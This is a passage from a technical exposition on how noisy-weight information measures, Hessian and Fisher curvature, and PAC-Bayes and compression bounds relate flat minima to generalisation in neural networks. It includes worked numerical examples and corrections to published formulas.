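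Another remedy is to measure the information in a network's predictions instead of its weights. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) does this, partly because the mutual information between a dataset and millions of weights is hard to estimate even when it is finite. This approach loses the connection with curvature, which exists only because the noise is in the weights.

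### Trading information against loss

Achille and colleagues choose the noise by minimising

C(Q) = E L(w) + β KL(Q‖P), averaging over weights w drawn from Q

L is the training loss, P is the coding prior and Q is the noisy-weight distribution. The trade-off parameter β is the number of nats of training loss that add as much to C as one nat of information. The information in the weights at level β is KL(Q*‖P), where Q* is the distribution that minimises C. At β = 1, C is the total bits-back code length for the weights and labels.

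When β is very high, Q is pushed towards P, so the weights hold no information and the network performs no better than chance. As β falls towards zero, the noise shrinks and the information grows. Each network therefore has a curve of information against loss instead of a single number, and Achille and colleagues care more about the curve's shape than its absolute height. They also stress that the noise is hypothetical. It is separate from the randomness of small-batch training, and Q does not express uncertainty about the right weights, as a Bayesian posterior would.

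If Q could be any distribution, the minimiser would be proportional to P(w) exp(−L(w)/β), the Gibbs form from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's overfitting argument. This distribution covers every region of low loss, so it describes the whole loss surface rather than one trained network. To measure a particular network's information content, Achille and colleagues centre Q on its trained weights.

Achille and Soatto motivate the penalty by splitting the expected cross-entropy loss into four terms. Three are never negative: the error that would remain even if the true source of the data were known, the relevant information that the weights fail to capture, and the network's failure to make good use of what they do capture. The fourth, which is subtracted, is the information that the weights hold about the training labels beyond anything the true source could predict, i.e. memorised labels. Training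 can therefore lower the loss by increasing this term. Computing it requires knowing the true source, so Achille and Soatto instead add an upper bound on it to the loss, first I(w; D) and then KL(Q‖P). This also penalises useful information.

Random labels illustrate the effect of β, which multiplies the information stored in the weights before it is added to the loss. With ten classes, memorising one random label lowers the loss by up to 2.303 nats, and the best possible code needs 2.303 nats to store it. Memorising therefore lowers the total only if β is below 1. Real labels share structure, so one rule can improve many predictions. A rule that takes 5,000 nats to describe and lowers the loss by one nat on each of 50,000 images is worth learning at any β below 10.

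The threshold of 1 assumes an ideal code. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019), a companion to the paper by Achille and colleagues, notes that the threshold changes when P is a broad Gaussian, because describing the same labels through the weights then takes a different number of nats.

### Gaussian noise and the Hessian

The simplest case has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and the same variance λ² for every weight, P = N(0, λ²I). The noisy-weight distribution is also Gaussian, Q = N(w*, S), where w* is a minimum of the training loss and S is the covariance we want to find. (In this section λ always belongs to the prior, and h₁, …, h_k are the eigenvalues of the Hessian H.) The divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula:

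KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ |w*|²/λ² + tr(S)/λ² + k log λ² − log det S − k ]

By the half-trace formula, the expected loss is about L(w*) + ½ tr(HS). Adding β times the divergence and setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

½ [ H + (β/λ²)I − βS⁻¹ ] = 0

so the best covariance is

S* = β (H + (β/λ²)I)⁻¹

The best noise variance along an eigenvector with curvature hᵢ is β/(hᵢ + β/λ²). This is close to β/hᵢ when the direction is steep, and rises to λ², the full variance of the prior, when it is perfectly flat, so the weights carry no information in a perfectly flat direction. The unrestricted Gibbs distribution has the same covariance when the loss is quadratic, although its centre lies between w* and zero. Centring the noise on the trained weights therefore does not distort its shape.

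Substituting S* into the divergence gives the information in the weights:

KL(Q*‖P) = |w*|²/2λ² + ½ Σᵢ [ log(1 + rᵢ) − rᵢ/(1 + rᵢ) ], with rᵢ = λ²hᵢ/β

For a single weight with trained value 0, prior variance 1 and β = 1, the ratio r is just the curvature:

| Curvature | Best noise (standard deviation) | Rise in expected loss (nats) | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
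| 100 | 0.0995 | 0.495 | 1.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 6.41 |

Raising the curvature from 100 to 1,000,000, a factor of 10,000, adds only 4.6 nats, because information grows as half the logarithm of the curvature. With many weights, the logarithms add, so when all the ratios are large, the information depends on curvature through the term ½ log det H.

Of the four meanings of flatness, the argument supports the one based on the volume of the low-loss region. That volume is proportional to one over the square root of det H, so ½ log det H is minus its logarithm, up to a constant. In the earlier comparison, minimum A had eigenvalues 100 and 1, and minimum B had two eigenvalues of 60. With prior variance 1, β = 1 and equal distances from the origin, A's curvature contributes 1.9 nats and B's contributes 3.1. A holds less information even though its steepest direction is steeper than B's.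 The largest eigenvalue alone is a poor guide to the total, because it enters through a single logarithm.

The information content also depends on where the minimum lies, through the first term, |w*|²/2λ². A weight of 4 adds 8 nats under a prior of variance 1, more than the difference between the curvatures 0 and 1,000,000 in the table. A flat minimum far from the centre of the prior can therefore hold more information than a sharp one close to it.

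Achille and colleagues print a different formula because they omit the factor of one half in the expansion of the loss. Their best covariance is (β/2)(H + (β/2λ²)I)⁻¹, which is correct for half the stated β. (Their formula for the information also subtracts k where the divergence gives k/2.) *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* keeps the factor of one half and gets S* as above. For one weight of curvature 100, omitting the factor raises the information from 1.81 to 2.15 nats. The error from this omission is at most ½ log 2, or 0.35 nats, per direction. It hardly affects comparisons between minima with the same number of steep directions, but it could be large in total for a network with a million weights.

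### Where the Gaussian derivation can fail

The derivation assumes that the loss is quadratic wherever the noise reaches, which Achille and colleagues ensure by requiring β to be small. The table shows that the best noise in a steep direction raises the loss by about β/2 nats, however steep the direction is. At β = 1, noise in 45,000 steep directions would therefore raise the loss by 22,500 nats, or 0.45 nats for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. That is a large change for a network that fits its data almost perfectly, and there is little reason to trust a quadratic approximation so far from the minimum. At β = 0.01 the same directions would add only 0.0045 nats per image. But the objective discourages memorisation only when β is around 1 or higher, where the derivation is less reliable.

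The point w* must also be a minimum. If H has a negative eigenvalue, the loss under the quadratic approximation falls without limit along the corresponding eigenvector, and there may be no best noise. Achille and colleagues replace H with the Fisher information matrix F, which has no negative eigenvalues, and apply the formula at any stage of training. This avoids the problem, but away from a minimum the gradient and the part of the Hessian that F leaves out still affect the true loss, so the result is more a convention than an approximation.

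Measuring the information content of a large network requires a finite prior variance, and the number of directions that count as steep depends on its value. If λ grows without limit, the best covariance tends to βH⁻¹ and the position term vanishes. But the information contains ½k log(λ²/β), which also grows without limit, so only differences between minima of the same network remain meaningful. Even these require every eigenvalue to be positive. In a ten-class network, each training image can contribute at most nine non-zero directions to F, so 50,000 images contribute at most 450,000. The CIFAR-10 network has 1,649,402 weights, so at least 1.19 million eigenvalues of F would be zero. F would then have no inverse, and the logarithm of its determinant would be minus infinity. With a finite λ, each of these directions adds zero nats.

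### Noise proportional to each weight

Achille and Soatto had earlier used noise that multiplies each weight instead of adding to it. Their noisy weight is wᵢ = εᵢŵᵢ, where ŵᵢ is the trained value and the logarithm of εᵢ is Gaussian with variance αᵢ. For small αᵢ, the noise has a standard deviation of about √αᵢ times the weight, so αᵢ = 0.01 means noise of roughly 10%. Their prior has a density proportional to 1/|w|, which spreads probability evenly over log |w|, so the range from 0.01 to 0.1 gets as much probability as the range from 1 to 10. The prior is improper because its total probability is infinite.

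In terms of log |w|, Q is a Gaussian with variance αᵢ and P is flat, so the divergence is −½ Σ log αᵢ + C. The constant C depends on how we cut off the infinite prior. A small change in log |wᵢ| moves the weight by wᵢ times that change. The expected rise in loss, with the factor of one half restored, is therefore ½ Σ αᵢwᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. The part of the objective that involves αᵢ is

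½ αᵢwᵢ²Hᵢᵢ − (β/2) log αᵢ

and its minimum is at αᵢ = β/(wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ). Leaving out C, the information in the weights is

½ Σᵢ log(wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ/β)

A weight of 2 with curvature 25 tolerates 10% noise at β = 1 and contributes 2.30 nats. Unlike in the Gaussian case, the tolerated noise depends on the curvature relative to the size of the weight, which becomes important when layers are rescaled.

To express the result in terms of flatness, Achille and Soatto use the fact that the average of several logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. With K weights, this gives

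information ≤ (K/2) [ log |w|² + log tr(H) − log(K²β) ]

so a minimum with a low trace and a small weight norm holds little information, up to C. The published version has β/2 in place of β, because it too omits the half from the expansion. It also prints an extra factor K in front of the last logarithm, in the statement of the result but not in its proof.

The bound can be loose. For two weights of 1 with curvatures 100 and 1, the information is 2.30 nats and the bound is 3.92. The bound is exact only when all the squared weights are equal and all the diagonal curvatures are equal, which is far from true in trained networks. It also gives only one direction of implication, and Achille and Soatto say explicitly that low information need not imply a flat minimum.

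Using only the diagonal of H brings back the problem that Hinton and van Camp had with independent noise. Suppose that two weights both equal 1, each has curvature 100, and the off-diagonal entry of H is 99. The eigenvalues are 199 and 1, and the small one means that one weight can rise a long way if the other falls by the same amount. Independent noise cannot make use of this and gives 4.61 nats, whereas noise with the best covariance gives 2.65.

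Small weights cause another problem. A weight of 0.02 with curvature 25 would get αᵢ = 100, so the noise would typically multiply or divide the weight by about 22,000. Its contribution is −2.30 nats, and the contribution falls without limit as the weight approaches zero. The formula is derived for small noise, so it holds only for weights with wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ well above β. Many weights in a trained network may not meet this condition.

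The constant C matters when we want an absolute value for the information. If we cut off the prior so that |w| lies between 0.000001 and 10, C is 1.36 nats per weight, or 2.2 million nats for the CIFAR-10 network. The counting bound of the previous section stops giving any guarantee at 50,000 nats. Achille and Soatto accept that their prior makes bounds on test error vacuous, and use the information to compare networks and control training.

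### What the coding prior decides

The two derivations give different answers for the same network because they use different codes. Achille and colleagues see the freedom to choose a code as a strength, since particular choices of P recover older definitions of information.

Suppose first that we know the distribution from which datasets come. Write Q̄ for the mixture of the noisy-weight distributions over all datasets. For any prior P,

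average of KL(Q‖P) over datasets = I(w; D) + KL(Q̄‖P)

The last term is the extra information that results from using a prior P other than the mixture Q̄. In the one-weight example, the slightly narrower prior added 0.013 nats. When P = Q̄, the term is zero and the average information in the weights equals Shannon's mutual information.

To compute this Shannon version, we would have to train on every possible dataset and then describe a distribution over millions of dependent weights. Achille and Soatto suggest a compromise that treats the weights as independent under P and gives each one its own distribution across datasets. We could estimate these separate distributions from repeated training runs, but the resulting information content would be higher than the Shannon version.

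With a fixed Gaussian prior, we can compute the information content from one dataset and one trained network. This prior leads to the determinant formula above, which Achille and colleagues call the Fisher version when F replaces H. Averaged over datasets, the formula gives an upper bound on the Shannon version, but the bound may be very loose. In a toy model where Achille and colleagues could estimate both, the Gaussian value was about a thousand times larger. The Shannon version has the closest link to test error, but nobody can compute it for a real network.

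*The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* adds a third choice of prior, in which the probability of a weight vector falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that prints it. Without noise, the information in the weights is then that length, known as Kolmogorov complexity, plus a constant. This measure needs no distribution over datasets and is finite for weights that a program can print, but no algorithm can compute it in general.

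*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objects to using the Fisher matrix F to measure what a network has learned. In the idealised limit of infinitely wide layers, with a squared-error loss, the trace of F stays constant throughout training. Networks in this limit still learn and generalise, so changes in the trace cannot explain how they do so. Real networks may behave differently, but the result shows that curvature can stay constant while a network learns to fit its labels. In the Gaussian formula, only the position term could then reflect the change.

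The determinant also combines all directions regardless of what kind of information each one holds. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained vision models on CIFAR-10 with added noise that the models could learn only by memorising. Projecting the weights onto the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues separated performance on the general task from memorisation of the noisy samples. They found the same effect in small transformers on a synthetic task, and derived it exactly in a simple linear model. If general and memorised information lie in partly different directions, two networks with the same determinant could generalise quite differently.

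### How far the weights move when the data change

Achille and colleagues try to connect the computable version with the Shannon one by bringing in the stability of training. A training procedure is stable if a small change in the dataset leads to only a small change in the final weights. They assume that d numbers describe the dataset smoothly, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the trained weights with respect to those numbers. With noise of covariance βF⁻¹, their approximation is

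I(w; D) ≈ entropy of D + ½ E log [ det(JᵀFJ) / (2πeβ)ᵈ ]

(The printed version omits the exponent d on β.) Curvature and instability enter the formula only through the product JᵀFJ. The information is low if changing the data barely moves the weights, or moves them only in directions that hardly affect the predictions.

For a network with one weight and a dataset described by a single standard Gaussian variable, the approximation becomes ½ log(J²F/β). With J = 1, F = 100 and β = 1, it gives 2.303 nats, while the exact value is 2.308. A minimum a hundred times flatter (F = 1) gives the same result if the weight moves ten times as far when the data change (J = 10). A flat minimum therefore guarantees that the weight holds little information about the dataset only if training is also stable.

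Achille and colleagues' conclusion that lowering either the curvature or the instability lowers the mutual information holds if the other factor stays fixed, but at an exact minimum the two are linked. The gradient is zero there, so a change in the data that shifts the gradient by G moves the minimum by J ≈ G/H. Taking F ≈ H, the product J²F is then G²/H, which for a given G rises as the minimum gets flatter. In the classical setting of the previous section, where the model is correct and data are plentiful, the average of G² across samples equals H. The two effects then cancel, and each weight holds about ½ log(1 + 1/β) nats, or 0.35 nats at β = 1, at any curvature.

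Neural network training need not follow this calculation. Gradient descent moves slowly along flat directions and may stop long before the weights have travelled the full distance G/H. In that case flat directions could be stable. But this stability would depend on the training procedure, and we would have to measure it, because the Hessian at the end of training is not enough to determine it. Achille and colleagues argue separately that training with small batches favours low curvature. Slides for the course *CS 103* (2019), which present the same theory, state that such claims "are not proved".

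The approximation assumes that F changes little when the dataset changes and that F is invertible, which it is not for very large networks. It also assumes that the weights nearly identify the dataset that produced them. They must therefore hold a lot of information about it, but the result is most interesting when they hold little. For example, when J²F/β is 0.25, the one-weight approximation gives −0.69 nats, although mutual information cannot be negative. The exact value is 0.11 nats.

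### From weights to activations

Adding noise to the weights also makes it possible to measure how much information a layer's activations carry about a new input. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that this quantity is infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs. Achille and colleagues define the *effective information* in the activations as the mutual information between the input x and the activations after adding the tolerated noise, with covariance βF⁻¹, to the weights. They reason that if a detail of the input disappears from the activations under noise that hardly changes the training loss, the network did not depend on that detail. The detail may still be present in the noiseless activations, and a separate program might be able to recover it.

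For small noise, the derivation takes three steps:

1. Let B be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights. The noisy activations are approximately Gaussian around their usual values, with covariance βBF⁻¹Bᵀ.
2. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the input. The Fisher information that the activations hold about the input is approximately Aᵀ(βBF⁻¹Bᵀ)⁻¹A.
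3. If the activations nearly identify the input, the effective information is the entropy of the input plus half the expected log determinant of that matrix, less a constant.

The published formula in the second step has BFBᵀ where it should have the inverse of BF⁻¹Bᵀ, but the conclusion still holds. A smaller F means more noise in the weights and therefore in the activations, so inputs become harder to tell apart.

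Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight of 3, with F = 100 and β = 1. The weight then tolerates noise of standard deviation 0.1. At an input of 2, this produces output noise of standard deviation 0.2, equivalent to noise of about 0.067 in the input. If F falls to 25, the noise doubles and the effective information falls by log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The determinant in the third step is useful only if the layer has at least as many units as the input has independent dimensions. Otherwise, some changes to the input leave the activations unchanged to first order, and the determinant is zero. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the last layers of a classifier often have far fewer units. For those layers, the second step still shows that less Fisher information in the weights means less in the activations, but the third step gives no usable value in nats.

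Achille and Soatto have a bound for the multiplicative case that avoids this determinant. They consider a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, with noise of the same α on every weight. They assume that the input's components are uncorrelated and not too heavy-tailed, and that the outputs are approximately Gaussian. Per output unit, the information about the input plus a measure of dependence between the units lies between g(α) and g(α) + c, where

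g(α) = −½ log(1 − e^(−α))

and c is at most 1 and shrinks as the input gets wider. The information in W, leaving out the constant C, fixes the noise through α = exp(−2 × information / number of weights in W). (The printed formula lacks the 2.) More information in the weights means a lower α and a higher g. The paper describes g as increasing in α, but it decreases, which is what the argument needs. At 2.30 nats per weight, α is 0.01 and g is 2.30 nats per unit. At 0 nats per weight, α is 1 and g is 0.23.

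In a multilayer network, no layer can carry more information about the input than any layer before it. Achille and Soatto therefore calculate the number of units times (g(α) + 1) for each layer and use the smallest result as a bound on the information in the last layer. A single narrow or noisy layer limits the information in every later layer. The bound requires each layer to receive its input only from the one before. In networks whose connections skip layers, it applies to whole blocks.

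They use these bounds to explain why trained networks ignore irrelevant variation such as lighting or position. A nuisance is a feature of the input that is independent of the label. If the activations retain all the input's information about the label, their information about any nuisance is at most their total information about the input minus their information about the label. With 5 nats in total and 2.3 about the label, at most 2.7 nats can concern nuisances. Limiting the total therefore forces the network to discard information about nuisances, provided it keeps the information about the label.

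The numerical guarantee is weak for wide networks. Because of the added 1, the bound for several layers never falls below one nat per unit of the narrowest layer, however noisy the weights are. If that layer has 192 units, the bound on information about the input is at least 192 nats, while specifying a ten-class label takes only 2.3. Reducing the information in the weights lowers the bound on what the activations carry, but in such a network the bound stays too high to show that the nuisances are gone from the activations.

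## Guarantees on the test error of noisy networks

PAC-Bayes bounds turn the divergence between the noisy-weight distribution Q and the coding prior P into a guarantee about new data.

### The theorem

Achille and colleagues use a version that McAllester (2013) states in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, based on work by Olivier Catoni. Fix P, δ and a trade-off parameter β above ½ before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N independent training examples, every distribution Q satisfies

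test loss ≤ 1/(1 − 1/(2β)) × [ training loss + (β L_max/N) × (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) ]

- The training loss is an average over the N training examples and over weights drawn from Q. The test loss is the same average for new examples.
- L_max is the largest possible loss on one example. For classification errors it is 1. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so McAllester caps it at a chosen value, and a higher cap makes each nat of information more expensive.
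- β sets the price of information, as before.
- δ is the allowed probability of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

If the loss is capped at L_max = 1, N times the term in square brackets equals the objective C(Q) from the previous section plus a constant, so the noise that minimises C(Q) also gives the lowest bound for the same β.

For classification errors, the proof takes four steps:

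1. For each weight vector w, let F = (N/β) × [(1 − 1/(2β)) × true risk − training error]. F is large when the training error is much lower than the true risk.
2. For any fixed w, the average of exp(F) over random training sets is at most 1. P does not depend on the data, so this still holds when we also average over weights drawn from P.
3. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. For all but a fraction δ of training sets, the average of exp(F) over P is therefore at most 1/δ.
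4. For any Q, the average of F over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(F) over P. Rearranging this gives the theorem.

Only the last step involves Q, and it holds for every Q at once, which is why Q can depend on the training data but P cannot.

Suppose a noisy network misclassifies 2% of 50,000 training images, KL(Q‖P) is 5,000 nats and δ is 0.05. With β = 1, the bound on the test error is 2 × (0.02 + 5,003/50,000), or 24%. With β = 0.75 or β = 2, it is 29%. We can try ten values of β and keep the best result if we replace log(1/δ) with log(10/δ), which adds only 2.3 nats. If the divergence were 25,000 nats, the bound at β = 1 would exceed 100%.

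The theorem requires β above ½, but the curvature formula for the information in the weights is most reliable when β is small. A trustworthy bound therefore requires measuring the loss under noise directly. Achille and colleagues expect that their Fisher version of the information would usually give a vacuous bound anyway.

### Why flatness needs a norm beside it

Let P and Q be Gaussians with the same variance σ² for every weight, with P centred on w₀ and Q on the trained weights w. The divergence is then |w − w₀|²/2σ². If the noise rarely pushes the loss above a cap of 1, the half-trace formula makes N times the square bracket approximately

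L(w) + ½σ² tr(H) + β|w − w₀|²/2σ²

plus a constant. More noise raises the second term and lowers the third. The best compromise is σ² = |w − w₀| √(β/tr(H)), where the two terms are equal and add up to

|w − w₀| √(β tr(H))

Because σ is part of P, we have to choose it from a list fixed in advance, at the cost of a few nats.

Flatness and distance from the prior's centre therefore enter as a product. With β = 1, a minimum with a trace of 1,000,000 at distance 10 contributes 10,000 nats, as does one with a trace of 250,000 at distance 20. The contribution depends on the trace because the noise is equal in every direction; with the optimal noise covariance, it would depend on the log determinant instead.

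In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) used a similar decomposition to argue that sharpness alone cannot control the generalisation gap. They split a PAC-Bayes bound into the training loss, the average rise in loss under noise, and a term containing the norm of the weights. Rescaling the weights alone can change the sharpness, which is why later measures normalise it. The norm is not enough either, because two multilayer networks with the same norm can differ greatly in sharpness, depending on how strongly their layers interact.

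They tested the idea on networks that fitted subsets of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels. Worst-case sharpness ranked the bigger networks correctly, but by the same measure, smaller networks trained on random labels were flatter than those trained on true labels. They then varied the amount of noise and plotted the average rise in loss against the divergence. The curves for true labels were clearly lower. At an average rise of 0.05, networks trained on random labels had larger norms.

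In another experiment, they trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images and a varying number of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the correct labels perfectly, but more random labels led to a higher test error. Sharpness again predicted this increase poorly. The norm predicted it better, both alone and combined with sharpness.

The plots are not guarantees, though. Neyshabur and colleagues made the noise depend on the size of each trained weight, and their formula for the divergence holds only if the prior has the same variances as the noise. Such a prior depends on the training data, so the theorem does not apply to it. Cheng and colleagues also describe the study as primarily qualitative.

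On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, yet wider networks had lower test errors. The combined measure fell as the width grew to 128 units, but it did not explain the further drop in test error at greater widths.

### The first informative bounds for large networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed what were, to their knowledge, the first bounds below 100% for trained networks with more weights than training examples. Their task was to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, using 55,000 training images. They first trained ordinary networks until the training error was almost zero. They then searched for a broad Q around the trained weights, in four steps:

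1. They gave each weight its own Gaussian, starting from the trained value.
2. They adjusted all the means and variances by gradient descent on an upper limit for the PAC-Bayes bound, with a smooth loss in place of the classification error.
3. They centred P on the random weights from which training had started, and picked its variance from a list fixed in advance.
4. They drew 150,000 networks from the final Q to estimate its training error, and allowed for the error of this estimate.

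The third step matters because swapping hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, so training could end at many equivalent settings of the weights. The random initial weights already favour some of these. Dziugaite and Roy found that a prior centred on those initial weights gave much better bounds than one centred on zero.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL(Q‖P), nats | Noisy network's test error | Bound |
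|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | 135.2% |

Dziugaite and Roy used a tighter form of the theorem than McAllester's, which would give about 24% for the first network instead of 16.1%.

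The divergences can be compared with the 38,100 nats needed to send 55,000 random binary labels. The first network needed about 13% of that, so it cannot have stored the labels one by one. The random-label network needed more than five times that amount, although its noisy version still got 11.2% of the labels wrong. Its divergence was this large partly because the search for Q was imperfect. The best Q for random labels would be close to P instead of fitting them, with an error near 50% and almost no information.

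The result supports the old argument about flat minima more directly than any earlier result. Training had reached a point inside a large region of low error, and that region was large enough to prove that the noisy network generalises. During the search, the trained weights stayed well within Q when the labels were true, but not when they were random. A bound based only on a norm of the weights did much worse. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network without regularisation, that bound became vacuous before the end of the first pass through the data.

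### Compression bounds, and whether flatness plays a part

The divergence can also be finite without noise. If P gives positive probability to individual networks, Q can put all its probability on one of them. KL(Q‖P) is then that network's code length, and the result is a version of the counting bound.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, built codes for this purpose. They start from random weights and train only within a random subspace, so a few coordinates determine the whole network. They round these coordinates to a small set of values, which they also adjust during training, and compress the result with a code that uses fewer bits for common values. The receiver knows the starting weights and the subspace in advance.

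Their best network for the ten MNIST digits took 0.38 kilobytes, or about 2,100 nats. The bound on its test error was 11.6%, compared with 46% for the best earlier compression bound. The bound was 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and 93.5% for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. When they shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, every bound was 100%.

Earlier compression bounds used flatness explicitly. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes how Arora and colleagues related a network's description length to how well its layers tolerate perturbations, and how Zhou and colleagues then worked with code lengths. They also added Gaussian noise to the compressed weights. Lotfi and colleagues dropped the noise, so neither curvature nor loss under noise appears in their bound. Tolerance to small changes can still help indirectly, because rounding moves the coordinates, but the bound would be equally good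 for a sharp network with the same code length and training error.

Lotfi and colleagues also compared small-batch training, which many researchers credit with finding flat minima, with training on the full dataset at every step. The bounds on test error were nearly the same: 11.55% and 11.20% on MNIST, and 74.68% and 75.3% for one network on CIFAR-10. They added no penalty for sharpness to the full-batch training. They did not compare the curvature of the solutions, so the result casts more doubt on the importance of small-batch noise than on the importance of flatness.

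Language models needed further changes because their cross-entropy has no maximum and the words in a document are not independent examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) credits Lotfi and colleagues with the first informative bounds for large language models, in 2024. They capped the loss by mixing some uniform probability into the predictions, and compressed the weights with SubLoRA, a method that restricts training to small, structured updates of the weight matrices. Their first bounds treated each document as one example. A later version used an inequality for dependent sequences to give bounds per token (word or word fragment).

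*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* then used 4-bit rounding of the trained weights. This again relies on a form of flatness, since rounding works only if the errors it introduces don't raise the loss much. *Requential Coding* (2026) obtained better bounds by compressing models with self-generated training data. For models trained on two billion tokens, these bounds improved with model size, as the true test loss did. The bounds from rounding were competitive only for small models trained on a lot of data for their size. The strongest recent guarantees for language models therefore depend less on this form of flatness than earlier ones did.

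### The volume of all weights that fit

*Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, by Maurer (2025), returns to volume. It concerns a single network drawn from the Gibbs distribution, proportional to P(w) exp(−aE), with the training error as E. Let V be the probability that a network drawn from P makes no training errors. If V is positive and the drawn network also makes none, then with probability at least 1 − δ

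true risk ≤ (log(1/V) + log(2√N/δ))/N

The counting bound has the same form, with log(1/V) in place of the code length. For networks that make training errors, a similar bound uses the prior volume of all networks with about the same training error or lower.

The bound depends on the total volume V of weights that fit the data, not on the width of the minimum that the network occupies. If K out of M equally likely networks fit the data perfectly, log(1/V) is log(M/K), so the bound for each of them tightens as K grows. A network drawn from the Gibbs distribution is rarely in a narrow minimum, but the bound is no worse when it is. Changing the weight coordinates doesn't affect the bound either, because the prior has to change with them and every volume stays the same.

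The required volume can be tiny. Maurer estimates that with 10,000 examples and a test error of about 1%, networks that fit nearly perfectly might make up only e⁻¹⁰⁰ of the prior P, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This makes the bound plausible, but drawing networks from P would in practice never find one that fits, so Maurer concludes that the bound seems impossible to compute.

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, found a way around this. The divergence from the Gibbs distribution to P equals an area under a curve:

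KL(Q‖P) = ∫ [E(s) − E(a)] ds, for s from 0 to a

E(s) is the average training error when the Gibbs parameter is s. Each unit of s over which this average stays 0.5 above its final value therefore adds half a nat. At a high a, a large network can fit both true and random labels, but the error falls at a much lower s with true labels. On 8,000 MNIST images in two classes, the true-label error dropped from 0.5 to 0.17 by s = 500 and to 0.1 by s = 1,000.

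Maurer and colleagues approximated these averages by training with added noise. On all ten digits, they obtained a bound of 24.7% for a fully connected network with a test error of 3.4%, and 20.3% for a convolutional network with a test error of 1.8%. These bounds are not strict guarantees, because controlling the approximation rigorously would require impractically small training steps. Instead, they calibrated the area using random labels, for which the true risk in a two-class problem is known to be one half. They rescaled the area until the random-label bound reached one half, then applied the same factor to the true labels. They justified this step only for a simplified linear model, and called its accuracy on real networks "a purely experimental finding".

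### What the bounds leave unproved

Most of these results, except for compression bounds, concern a noisy network, while people normally use the trained weights at the centre of Q. In the first row of Dziugaite and Roy's table, the trained network had a test error of 1.8%, lower than the noisy network's 3.4%, but their theorem does not guarantee this. If the average error is at most 16.1%, then at most half of the networks drawn from Q can have an error above 32.2%. The trained network could still be one of these, since a single point has probability zero under a Gaussian. Maurer's bound covers individual networks, but only those drawn at random from the Gibbs distribution. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) raises the same objection to compression, that a bound for the rounded or compressed network need not hold for the original.

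Held-out images give a better estimate of the test error than a PAC-Bayes bound does. For Dziugaite and Roy's networks, the held-out images gave an upper limit of about 3%. A PAC-Bayes bound might also help explain why the test error is low, but a loose bound leaves most of the effect unexplained. In Dziugaite and Roy's table, the bound rises from 16.1% to 22.3% as the networks grow, while the test error hardly changes. The compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues are also lower for smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better. Valle-Pérez and Louis want a bound to rise and fall with the true error. By that standard, both kinds of bound have an important failing, because they do not track how the error changes with network size.

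A tight bound can also be uninformative. Some researchers train a network on part of the data, centre the prior on its weights and compute the bound from the rest of the data. Lotfi and colleagues obtained error bounds of 1.4% on MNIST and 16.6% on CIFAR-10 this way, but found that the network used for the prior was already about as good as the final one. The bound was therefore little more than a test on held-out data, and it did not limit the information stored while the prior network was being trained.

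Under all these bounds, a large low-loss region near the centre of the prior implies a small generalisation gap, but the converse does not hold. A sharp minimum may have a vacuous bound and still predict new data well.

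## Networks with the same function and different sharpness

A sharp minimum can have a low test error because very different weights can compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues used this fact to turn any well-trained ReLU network into one that makes identical predictions but lies at a much sharper minimum. Their constructions cover all four meanings of flatness. Some of these constructions also change the information in the weights, by an amount that depends on the coding prior.

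### Layer rescaling

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. If we multiply the first layer's weights and offsets by c and divide the second layer's weights by c, the factors cancel and the network's output stays the same for every input. In a deeper network, each layer can have its own factor, as long as the factors multiply to 1 and the offsets change to match.

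The smallest example is a network with two weights, f(x) = w₂w₁x, and one training example with x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². (A ReLU between the two weights would make no difference here as long as w₁ is positive.) The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and at all these minima the network computes f(x) = x. The Hessian at such a point has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The top eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The second minimum is therefore about fifty times sharper, but it has the same test error because the network computes the same function.

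Rescaling by c divides the second derivatives within the first layer by c², multiplies those within the second layer by c², and leaves the mixed ones unchanged.

### Volume, eigenvalues and worst-case loss

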